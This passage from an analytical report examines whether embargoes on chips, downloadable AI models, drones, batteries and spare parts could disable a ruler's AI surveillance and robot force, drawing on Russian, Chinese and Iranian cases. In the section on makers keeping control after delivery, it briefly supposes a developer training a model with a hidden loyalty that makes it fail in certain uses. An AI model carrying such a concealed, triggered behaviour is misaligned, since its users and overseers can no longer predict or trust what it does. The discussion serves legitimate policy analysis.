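| Motors | Mostly Chinese firms, which also make about nine-tenths of the strongest magnets | Very | Ten years or more if dry | Motors from electric bicycles and appliances |
| Batteries | China makes over three-quarters of lithium-ion cells; South Korea and Japan make most of the rest | Very | Two to five years, losing capacity | Cells from cars and bicycles; petrol engines in larger machines |
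| Networks | Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia; a few satellite operators | Moderately to very | Five to ten years for ground equipment; satellite service stops at once | Fibre-optic cable, radio, more computing on the machine itself |
| Electricity and fuel | Domestic power stations and refineries, or neighbours | Depends on the country | Hours for electricity, weeks or months for fuel | Generators, solar panels |
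| Spare parts | The original maker and firms that copy its parts | Depends on the model | Months to years | Parts from broken machines, 3D printing |
| Software updates | The developer of each product | Often a single supplier | Old versions usually keep running | Free software, local programmers |
| Technicians | Manufacturers, universities, armies | Little | Months to train an operator, years for an engineer | Foreign contractors, AI assistance |

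The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, whose production passes through several bottlenecks. For instance, only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Whether governments can use this control depends largely on how easily smugglers can get finished chips.

Most of a robot's body comes from China. China dominates the supply of magnets, battery cells and small drones, and Ryan and colleagues call it the largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. A Western embargo on an ally of China would therefore cut off the best chips and some heat sensors, but the ruler could still buy motors, batteries and ordinary cameras. An embargo that China joined would cover nearly everything in the table. China would be the hardest target because it makes most of these goods itself, apart from the best chips.

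Cameras and their software are especially hard to withhold. In the interview with Gould, Feldstein compared surveillance tools to conventional arms rather than nuclear weapons, because so many companies can make them. American, European, Israeli and Chinese firms have all sold such tools to autocrats. In this view, withholding the tools raises their price and keeps the very best ones out of reach, but the buyer usually finds something similar elsewhere.

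That search for other suppliers can leave a ruler with a mix of machines that are hard to use together. Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, but the manufacturers follow no common standard, and Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, reports that this makes the robots hard to operate on a large scale. The problem would be worse for a ruler under an embargo. If he buys whatever smugglers can deliver, he ends up with many models in small numbers, and a battery or motor from one may not fit another. How much this matters depends on how often the machines fail.

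A brief loss of electricity would do a ruler more harm than a brief loss of any other input, because a data centre without power stops at once. But many countries generate their own electricity, and a government can supply its security forces first and leave households without power.

Technicians are the only input that can defect. A ruler could pay a few hundred engineers much better than an army of conscripts and watch them more closely. But if they refused to work, they might be hard to replace at short notice because few others could do the job, particularly if they were foreign contractors whose own government had ordered them to leave.

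### Why an embargo on software is so weak

A buyer has to keep importing motors because they wear out, but one copy of a program can serve any number of machines and never wears out. An embargo on software therefore works only if the supplier keeps control of it after the sale.

A hosted AI model runs on the developer's computers and the customer uses it over the internet, so the developer can close an account or block a whole country within minutes. A police force that relied on a hosted model would lose it on the day the developer's government ordered a cut-off, unless it kept its access through a foreign company or a false identity.

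A downloadable model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without an internet connection, and the developer cannot recall it or find out who is using it. Strong models of this kind are free, and the best, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading hosted models. That lag hardly matters for reading posts or summarising police reports.

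Security services adopt such models quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. By February, Hangzhou had announced that its city management system was using the model. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements during the year, mentioning uses such as predicting risks and dispatching officers. Prison authorities in Fujian reported using DeepSeek to profile inmates. Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what these systems can do, so the announcements are better evidence of demand than of results.

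DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary pocket-sized hard disk. A server with eight high-end chips can run the model. Existing copies would still work under an embargo that began today, so governments that want to deny AI to a ruler have to concentrate on the chips.

Free models also make training chips less important than their place at the top of the table suggests. A ruler can download a model instead of training one, and adapting it with local data takes far fewer chips than training from scratch. Even full training may not require an enormous stock of chips. DeepSeek trained the model on which R1 is based with 2,048 chips in about two months, though those figures exclude earlier research, and the work required engineers whom few countries have.

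Some software does give a supplier lasting influence. Ryan and colleagues find that most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, are too weak in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages for the surveillance the Chinese government wants, so the state is paying for its own models. A poorer ruler whose opponents speak a language with few speakers might have to do without such models. Censorship and prediction software also needs frequent updates because people invent new code words, whereas a face-recognition system can work for years with few updates. Phone spyware goes out of date fastest because phone makers keep fixing the security flaws it relies on.

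Makers can also keep some control over their machines after delivery. When Russian soldiers took tractors and harvesters from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol in 2022 and shipped them to Chechnya, the dealer locked them remotely. A manufacturer could likewise ground a drone that has to contact its server before takeoff. Skilled programmers can often remove such a lock, and a cautious ruler would have them test the machines offline before a crisis. In principle, a foreign developer could also train a model to fail when a regime used it against a crowd. Hidden loyalties of this kind, which the Forethought report describes, are harder to rule out than a lock because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation.

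### A model force for the calculations

Estimating how long an embargo would take to disable such a force requires knowing its size. No country has a force of this kind whose size is public, so the calculations below use an invented one, called the model force, with 10,000 drones and ground robots, 100,000 cameras and 5,000 AI chips.

Each number is plausible when set against something real:

- Cameras: 100,000 is about a third of Moscow's network. Pudong, a single district of Shanghai, had at least 290,000 connected cameras by 2021. The model force could therefore watch a medium-sized capital closely, but not a whole country.
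- Drones and robots: Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has set a target of at least 50,000 ground robots, which could eventually take over up to a third of infantry tasks at the front, according to ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026). The model force has a fifth of that number. For policing, the Chinese city of Jiujiang reported more than 560 police drones for 4,200 square kilometres. At the same density, 10,000 machines would cover about 75,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Panama.
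- Chips: here there is no good public figure to compare with. If one chip can analyse 40 video streams, which is an assumption, 100,000 cameras take up 2,500 chips. The other 2,500 could run about 310 copies of a model the size of R1, each able to serve many users at once.

The number of chips is the most uncertain estimate. Many cameras now recognise faces on their own small chips, and a force that used them would need fewer chips in its data centres. It might need more if it analysed every drone's video centrally and in detail.

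The model force would still need people. If a fifth of the drones and robots are working at any time and one operator supervises four of them, the force needs 500 operators on duty, or 2,000 for four shifts, plus technicians and officers to make arrests. It is too small to replace Iran's 190,000 Guards, and it would not last long against a foreign army. Bidochko describes a rescue in Ukraine in which the Russians destroyed six robots before the seventh brought back one trapped soldier.

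## Can chips be kept from a sanctioned government?

Governments that restrict chip exports usually hope for a total cutoff. Controls can also raise the price or force the buyer to wait or settle for older chips. Arguments about whether controls "work" often merge these outcomes. One smuggled shipment proves that the cutoff isn't total, but it doesn't show whether controls raised the price or caused a delay. A company racing to build the best AI model can lose because of a year's delay, but a police force that wants 5,000 chips for its cameras and drones, like the model force, can buy them years before it needs them.

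### Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and eight other governments restricted sales of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, from integrated circuits to bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics study, follows Russia's monthly imports of these goods. Imports immediately fell to well under half their earlier average, and direct sales from the sanctioning countries nearly stopped. In late 2022, Chinese exporters began to fill the gap.

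It is unclear how much of Russia's lost supply was replaced, and even KSE Institute's own findings differ. KSE Institute (2023) found that imports of critical components had fully recovered, with semiconductors above their old level, before component imports fell by 14% in early 2023. KSE Institute (2024) put imports of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 at $8.77 billion, only 10% less than before the sanctions. In its 2026 study, the institute finds that imports have been down by more than half for an extended period.

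Much of this disagreement probably comes from the data. Until 2023, researchers could get fairly complete Russian customs records through unofficial channels. Since then they have had to rely on reports from Russia's trading partners, which have reasons to hide the trade. Risinger and colleagues admit that their figures undercount it. Figures for the most sensitive chips have the same problem. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* finds that partners reported exporting only a third to a half as much in 2022 and 2023 as before the invasion. Yet the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* concludes that the supply of controlled microelectronics rose steadily during 2023. The 10% decline is the more believable figure for 2023, but nobody outside Russia has equally good records for later years.

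Russia's own figures are also an unreliable measure of its chip imports. TechSpot reports that the Russian customs service counted 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 the year before, while chips kept arriving through unofficial channels.

All these totals except the processor count are in dollars, so they don't show the full effect. If Russia spent 10% less and paid 50% more for each item, it received 40% fewer items. The average price increase was probably smaller, but the example shows how a small fall in spending can mean a large fall in goods.

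The price increase is also hard to measure. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a later edition of the KSE study, calculate that by 2025 Russia was paying Chinese sellers about four times as much as China's other customers paid, or 300% more. Yet across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. Both results can be true because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. If a Chinese firm sells a part to everyone else for $10, the average world price is $30, and Russia pays $40, then Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price.

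Sanctions explain only part of the premium. Russia already paid Chinese sellers more than other buyers did in 2021, perhaps because its companies bought better goods within the same customs category. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) find that Russia's overall import prices rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, and that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost supply for two-thirds of strategic products. The premium is easiest to explain for machine tools. Russia used to buy most of them from the sanctioning countries and can now get them almost only from China, whose sellers charge it about four times what others pay.

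China's share of Russia's imports of the listed goods has risen from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. The exception is the most sensitive chips, for which Hong Kong became the main source, although its sales do not replace even what Dutch suppliers used to send. Some of these chips are probably Western products that traders resell at a markup.

American threats quickly shrank one supply route. India's monthly exports to Russia of a group of listed goods that includes navigation equipment and electronic components grew from at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling payments for such trade. By September, the exports had fallen to $7 million. Indian banks need access to dollars more than they need Russian customers. Chinese sellers were harder to influence.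 The premium that Russia paid them did not immediately rise when Washington authorised such sanctions on foreign banks in December 2023.

Parts found in Russian weapons show that the controls do not keep all Western components out of Russia. bne IntelliNews reports a KSE count in which companies from sanctioning countries had made 95% of the parts found in Russian weapons on the battlefield, and American companies 72%. The count presumably leaves out Russian parts, since these made up 14% of the components in one unexploded missile. The maker's name on a chip is not evidence of who sold it to Russia or when. Russian buyers also stocked up before the invasion. Their monthly purchases of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million in 2021 to $63 million that December. But Russian engineers evidently still design weapons around Western chips, which leaves them vulnerable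 to tighter controls.

Chip controls delayed Russia by some months in 2022 and caused a lasting increase in the price it paid. They probably reduced the number of weapons it could build, but they did not stop it from building missiles and drones.

### The American rules on AI chips

The American controls on China, by contrast, are meant to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to develop and run the most advanced AI models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long trend towards stricter rules, "albeit in fits and starts".

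- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with weaker versions that it could still sell there.
- October 2023: the department tightened the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers.
- January to May 2025: the Biden administration announced a licensing system for the whole world, and the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.
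- April to July 2025: the department required a licence for the H20, then relented. China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
- January 2026: the department began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, with a 25% tariff and a limit on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.
- November 2026: a new rule restricted the renting of chips and required licences for five more countries.

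The November rule closes a large gap. Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed in its May guidance (BIS, 2026), but they could generally rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in a country under an American arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists China, Iran, Cuba and North Korea among these countries. Five countries where the department sees a high risk that chips will be passed on now need licences of their own: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

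The rule's threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip first shipped in 2022. That is very few for training a leading model, but if each chip can analyse 40 video streams, as assumed for the model force, they could serve about 30,000 cameras. A ruler who relied on rented chips could lose access to them as quickly as to a hosted model.

Some of China's chip shortage is its own government's choice. In early 2026, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H200, and they relaxed this only about six months later, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had legally entered mainland China by November.

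### How many banned chips reach China?

Smugglers have brought in many more than that. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power, so a newer chip may count as two or more.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported missing in indictments and press investigations, and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each seems to handle. The median estimates are similar, at about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, but both depend on guesses. The police and the press may have found anything from 10% to 80% of the smuggling.

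Megaspeed, a Singapore company, accounts for almost two-fifths of the computing power in the listed cases. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If both companies are right, the evidence of smuggling is much weaker than it looks from the total. But Grunewald cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

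Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on informants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $40,000 a chip, the difference would pay for about 80,000 chips from Malaysia alone. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that the buyers included organisations the US government had singled out by name.

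An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is lower, but its range overlaps. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Demand for banned chips also changes when the rules change. During the three months in 2025 when the H20 needed a licence, smugglers reportedly brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips.

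### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China can also get around the controls by making its own chips, but so far this has been only a partial solution. Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them this year. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and the best has about half the computing performance of an Nvidia H100. Huawei's total output will be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

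Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China has only begun to make in quantity. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the company to use up its stock of foreign parts this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls come closest to a cutoff here, because the machines and materials for making advanced chips are harder to smuggle than the chips themselves.

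Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, often argued that controls only speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. He had an interest in selling there, but the figures partly support him. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022, so nobody can tell how much of this growth the controls caused.

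The Insider's further claim that DeepSeek trained its V4 model only on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips is hard to believe. DeepSeek released a preview of the model on 24 April 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The Ascend 950 had reached mass production only that winter, in a version for running models, and Huawei planned the version with faster memory for the end of the year.

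China has much less computing power than the United States, but enough to stay close behind. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of China's computing power.

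Despite this shortage, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. This must be partly because research results and techniques cross borders more easily than hardware. The shortage may limit how many customers a company can serve more than how good its best model is. So the controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive in China and have probably contributed to a delay. No one knows how long that delay would be without smuggling or rented chips.

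### Chips in surveillance systems

Even a long delay in getting newer chips makes little difference to surveillance. A face-recognition system that worked well on the chips of 2022 still works on them in 2026. American controls on AI chips also don't cover most of the small processors inside cameras.

The United States has therefore also targeted camera makers. In October 2019 it put Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest in China, on its export blacklist for their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. American companies have since needed a licence to sell them parts. The Insider notes that Dahua is still a major supplier to the Chinese police. China now has more than 600 million surveillance cameras. The blacklisting may have raised Dahua's costs and lost it foreign customers, but it did not leave Chinese police short of cameras.

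The best-known case in Iran is that of Tiandy, another Chinese company, which sold video surveillance equipment to the Revolutionary Guards. Its recorders contained Intel processors. In December 2022 the United States blacklisted Tiandy, partly for helping the Guards obtain American goods, and Intel stopped supplying it. Iran had other sources. The Insider reports that FindFace, a face-recognition program by the Russian company NtechLab, has appeared there, and that China supplies Iran with servers and processors. Nobody has published a reliable count of the foreign chips in either country's systems, so we don't know how many cameras would stop working if those chips failed.

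Russia's problems with AI surveillance suggest that chips are often not the main obstacle. Only about 7% of its 15 million cameras were connected to AI in May 2026, though that is still about a million, ten times as many as the model force has. Sanctions may be one reason for the low share, since Russia pays extra for chips. But the Federal Security Service also lost a project for predicting protests because the contractor, which had won state business through its connections, could not build the system.

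### Five thousand chips in proportion

A national AI industry needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it used 50,000 to train a single model. Epoch AI's central estimate is that all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 provided about as much computing power as one American laboratory, xAI, had at the time. Smuggling is only a supplement for an industry that large, but a police force needs far fewer chips.

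Two cases are each large enough to compare with the model force. According to GZERO Media, an Indian pharmaceutical company reportedly sold Russian companies more than 1,000 servers containing H100s between April and August 2024, when India's exports of listed goods to Russia were rising sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against one man over 917 smuggled servers. The table assumes eight chips per server, the usual number in large machines of this kind.

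| Flow | Number of chips | 5,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Sale by one Indian company to Russia, 2024 | about 8,000 | 63% |
| Servers in one smuggling case, 2026 | about 7,300 | 68% |
| Smuggled to China in 2024 (CNAS) | 140,000 | 3.6% |
| Smuggled to China in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 280,000 | 1.8% |
| Smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 (Epoch AI) | 466,000 (range 211,000 to 1,086,000) | 1.1% (range 0.5% to 2.4%) |
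| Made by Huawei in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1,500,000 | 0.3% |

In 2025, smugglers brought more than 5,000 chips a week into China. Enforcement would have had to stop more than 98% of them to keep the year's total below 5,000. American officials would consider a 90% reduction a major success, but it would still let in enough chips each year for five such forces.

A poor and isolated government could not smuggle chips as easily as China, which has rich companies, many trading partners and an open domestic market for banned chips. Few rulers have these advantages. The Indian sale to Russia is a better comparison for them, because Russia was under much heavier sanctions than China and still seems to have obtained, within five months, more chips than the model force needs. But this was only one reported sale, and Russia is a large country with money to spend.

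The price would not stop most oil states either. At about $40,000 each, 5,000 of Nvidia's newer chips cost $200 million. They would cost $400 million on China's black market, where prices can be twice the normal level, and $800 million at four times the normal price, which is what Russia pays Chinese sellers. Iran's crude exports were worth $139 million a day this spring, so even $800 million was less than six days' income. Since July the blockade has cut off most of that income, and it probably does more than the export controls to keep expensive chips out of Iran. Older chips cost less and are good enough for cameras.

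An embargo can still delay a government's purchases. A ruler who starts buying chips during an uprising may well be too late, and a new system also takes time to install. But a ruler who has planned ahead will already own the chips when the embargo begins, and it can then only prevent their replacement.

### China as a second supplier

A sanctioned government can also buy openly from China. Huawei's chips are weaker than H100s, so matching the computing power of 5,000 H100s would take about 8,500 of them, which Huawei makes in two days. Chinese factories can barely meet demand at home, but an order of this size would hardly be noticeable. The Insider reports that China already supplies servers, processors and finished software to Russia, Iran and North Korea. It expects China to export complete surveillance systems without Western parts as Huawei's production grows.

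A sanctioned government that turned to China for chips would become dependent on China instead. The premium Russia pays Chinese sellers, for example, rose along with their share of its imports. A smaller country would have even less bargaining power. Beijing could also ask for something other than money, such as a port, a vote at the United Nations or the handover of a dissident.

China may soon have better legal means of withholding AI technology. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps, and that it exempts technology that is already public. A police force could therefore keep using a free Chinese model that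 it had downloaded, but having a Chinese company install a better, restricted one on its own computers might require Beijing's permission. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse, though it is doubtful that Beijing would count suppressing protests against a friendly government as misuse.

An effective chip embargo on any ruler friendly to China would thus need China's consent. China might agree if the ruler had become an embarrassment, or if the United States offered something in return, such as better access to the foreign memory chips that Huawei lacks. The ruler would have to worry that the two governments might strike a bargain he could not influence.

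## How long do machines keep working without spare parts?

How long a ruler can use machines he bought before an embargo depends on how fast they break down and how many he can repair or replace. Iran has kept a large fleet of American warplanes going since the makers stopped supplying parts in 1979, and Russia has done the same with Western airliners since 2022. In both cases some experts predicted that the aircraft would soon stop flying, but the decline took far longer.

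### Iran's American warplanes

Iran had about 450 American fighters when its war with Iraq began in September 1980. The most advanced were its F-14s. The United States had delivered 79 of them in the late 1970s. After the 1979 revolution, spare parts stopped coming, the American technicians went home, and the new government purged many of the pilots.

The CIA memo *Iran*, completed in May 1980, predicted that few if any Iranian F-14s would be airworthy after December if they kept deteriorating at the same rate. Ground crews were already taking parts from some F-14s to repair others. The air force flew its older F-4s and F-5s perhaps 10% to 20% as much as before the revolution, partly to save parts. Yet when fighting with Iraq broke out in September, Iran had about a dozen F-14s back in service within days, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*.

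The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) estimates how many fighters could still fly four years later.

| Type | Owned, September 1980 | Operational, September 1980 | Lost in the war by July 1984 | Operational, July 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 195 | 98 | 100 | 35 |
| F-5 | 175 | 105 | 90 | 20 |
| F-14 | 76 | 30 | 6 | 15 |
| All | 446 | 233 | 196 | 70 |

Combat explains much of the decline in F-4s and F-5s, so the F-14s are a better test of an embargo's effect. Iran lost only six F-14s in the war, but the number able to fly halved in under four years, falling about 17% a year.

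Smithsonian magazine gives higher figures than the CIA, reporting that Iran at first tried to keep about 60 F-14s operational but had to cut this to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. The CIA may well have counted too few, because Iran flew 25 F-14s over Tehran in 1985. But the higher figures imply a similar rate of decline, about 14% a year.

The two sources disagree more about the cause. Smithsonian magazine blames heavy flying and a lack of qualified mechanics, and explicitly rules out a lack of parts. The CIA blames both a lack of parts and problems with personnel. About 120 foreign technicians carried out or supervised the most difficult repairs. Some of Iran's own technicians sabotaged aircraft, mostly out of rivalry with the pilots, and the air force kept others against their will because it could not replace them. An embargo on parts probably does more damage when a ruler has also driven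 away the people who know how to manage without them.

How easily Iran could find a part depended on who else used it. Tyres and seats were easy to buy. Parts for the F-14 were almost impossible to get, because only the United States made them. Airlines also flew the Boeing 707 and 747, so Iran re-registered its military ones as civilian and bought parts for them that way. This is probably one reason most of its military transport aircraft still worked at the end of 1983, when the CIA counted them from satellite and aerial images for *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984).

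The same images showed a slight increase in flyable aircraft in late 1983, which surprised the analysts. They guessed that Iran had become better at cannibalising wrecks or was flying aircraft with some systems broken. By the following summer, Iran had nearly used up the parts in its wrecks, and its attempts to make engine parts for the F-4 had mostly failed. Aircraft that could fly were also not necessarily ready to fight. Iran stopped using the F-14's long-range missile in 1986 because it had run out of batteries for it.

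After that the decline almost stopped. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015) reports that Iran had at least 12 flyable F-14s in 2015 and had just repaired one that had stood idle for 14 years. About a dozen were usually active when Israel bombed Iran in 2025, according to Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s*. Task & Purpose credits cannibalisation, improvised local manufacture and the black market. The embargo thus helped to remove most of the fleet within a few years, but Iran kept about a dozen in service for more than four decades.

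### Russia's airliners since 2022

Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft in February 2022. About 70% were foreign-made, and these carried 95% of the traffic, according to the Carnegie Endowment. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments banned sales of aircraft and parts, and Boeing and Airbus ended their technical support. Foreign owners recovered 77 leased jets, and Russia kept the rest.

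In *February 2022 Letter*, the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia (2022) expected stocks of parts, and parts taken from other planes, to keep Russia's Western-built airliners flying for "a few weeks or months". According to Air Freight News' *Russian air travel could disappear as planes aren't serviced*, analysts at the bank Jefferies predicted six months to a year of fairly normal flying and thought the fleet might be largely out of service within a few years. Tegler (2022) was closer to what happened, suggesting in *Though Cut Off From Western Support, Russian-Seized Airliners Could Still Fly* that the jets could fly for years.

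By late 2025, Russia's aviation authority counted 1,135 commercial aircraft and generously called 1,088 of them airworthy. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) reports a June 2026 finding by the newspaper Kommersant that 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines were not flying. That is about 19%, twice the normal share. Still, experts told Kommersant that this was "not a bad result" after more than four years of sanctions. Russian airlines carried 79.6 million passengers in the first nine months of 2026, according to Russia's transport ministry. At that pace they will carry somewhat over 100 million this year, compared with more than 120 million in 2019.

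Aboulafia later told DW's *Sanctions* that the airlines had lasted longer than he expected because they had stock, some parts got past the sanctions, and mechanics improvised and took parts from other aircraft. The loss of most international routes left airlines with spare aircraft to take apart. Finnish journalists found that Russia had imported at least €1 billion worth of sanctioned aircraft parts through 360 companies by mid-2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025).

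Airlines also still strip aircraft for parts. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, cited by Espreso, says that state-controlled Aeroflot is buying eight Boeings solely to dismantle them, and that a state fund is financing the deal, worth about $130 million.

The shortage has hit some airlines much harder than others. The Aeroflot group had only about 10% of its aircraft out of service in June, while S7, the largest private airline, had 33 of 104. Aeroflot's budget subsidiary Pobeda was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s. Two likely reasons for the difference are Aeroflot's state money and S7's newer technology. In January 2025, S7 could not use 31 of its 39 Airbus A320neos and A321neos, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025). A manufacturing fault in one of the engines for these newer jets had grounded many of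 them in other countries too, but airlines there could send their engines back to the maker. A ruler's police would probably have first claim on money and parts, like Aeroflot, but they might have S7's problem if they had bought the newest machines.

Breakdowns of Russian airliners have become much more common, but it is less clear that crashes have. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) reports that by September 2023, the lack of parts had made Russian airlines' aircraft twice as likely to malfunction as before the war. The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe, which works from exile, later counted over 800 malfunctions that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, compared with just over 200 in the same months of 2024. The figures come from a channel that monitors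 aviation incidents, so better reporting may explain part of the increase.

Data on deaths are mixed. Russian authorities reported that commercial aviation accidents rose from 8 in 2023 to 17 in 2024 and deaths from 12 to 37, according to The Moscow Times' *Government Launches Airline Safety Inspections After Aviation Accidents Double* (2025). But JACDEC, a German company that tracks airline safety, sees no clear trend over the past decade, when an average of about 30 people died each year. The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* quotes its head as saying that missing parts made schedules less reliable, "but not to an extent where aircraft actually crash". A single crash of an Antonov built in 1976 killed 48 people in 2025, and investigators think crew error was the most likely cause. For all civil aviation in Russia and several neighbouring countries, the Interstate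 Aviation Committee's *IAC has prepared a Report on State of Aviation Safety for 2025* counts 31 accidents that year, down from 46.

Airlines seem to have avoided more crashes partly by cancelling flights when something broke. A ruler's drones carry no passengers, so he could keep flying them in worse condition and accept that some would crash.

Russia has had little success replacing its aircraft. Its factories delivered five airliners in the first three years of the war, although the government had planned for more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year, Russian airlines have lost nearly 60*. RFE/RL reports that airlines are returning 12 mothballed aircraft to service this year, including a type that Russia had withdrawn over safety concerns. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reports that Russia has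 asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, although Vietnamese airlines that agreed would risk American sanctions. These are signs of difficulty, but the fleet is still flying more than four years after analysts expected it to stop.

### Chips, drones, batteries and cameras

Failure rates in ordinary use give some idea of how long a large force of drones and AI chips would keep working under an embargo. No country has run such a force under an embargo for as long as Iran has run its F-14s.

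AI chips are fairly durable. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of them. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The true rate was probably lower, since a fault that stops a training run does not always ruin the chip.

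Shengkun Cui and colleagues at the University of Illinois published newer figures in 2025 from a supercomputer with 1,056 Nvidia chips. Memory errors were about three times as frequent on H100s as on the older A100s, but other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. Cui's team estimated that a larger system would need about 5% more chips than its work required, to make up for those that fail.

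A police force can tolerate such failures better than an AI company. A single bad chip can stop a training run that uses thousands, whereas the failure of a chip that analyses 40 video streams interrupts only those streams. If the model force started with 5,000 chips and lost 9% of the remaining ones each year without replacing any, it would still have about half after seven and a half years. It might also get some repaired. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen, China, were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month.

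In a 2022 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found that Ukrainian quadcopters survived about three flights on average in war. Police drones would last much longer, because few crowds can shoot them down or jam their signals as an army can, but good public figures on their lifespan are scarce.

A ruler may run out of batteries before running out of drones. Makers commonly rate drone batteries for 200 to 400 charges. Keeping 1,000 drones in the air around the clock, with each flying for half an hour per charge, would take 48,000 charges a day. At 400 charges per battery, this would wear out 120 batteries a day, or nearly 44,000 a year. A large stockpile would help only for a few years because batteries also age in storage. The ruler would have to fly the drones less or keep finding cells from electric bicycles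 and cars.

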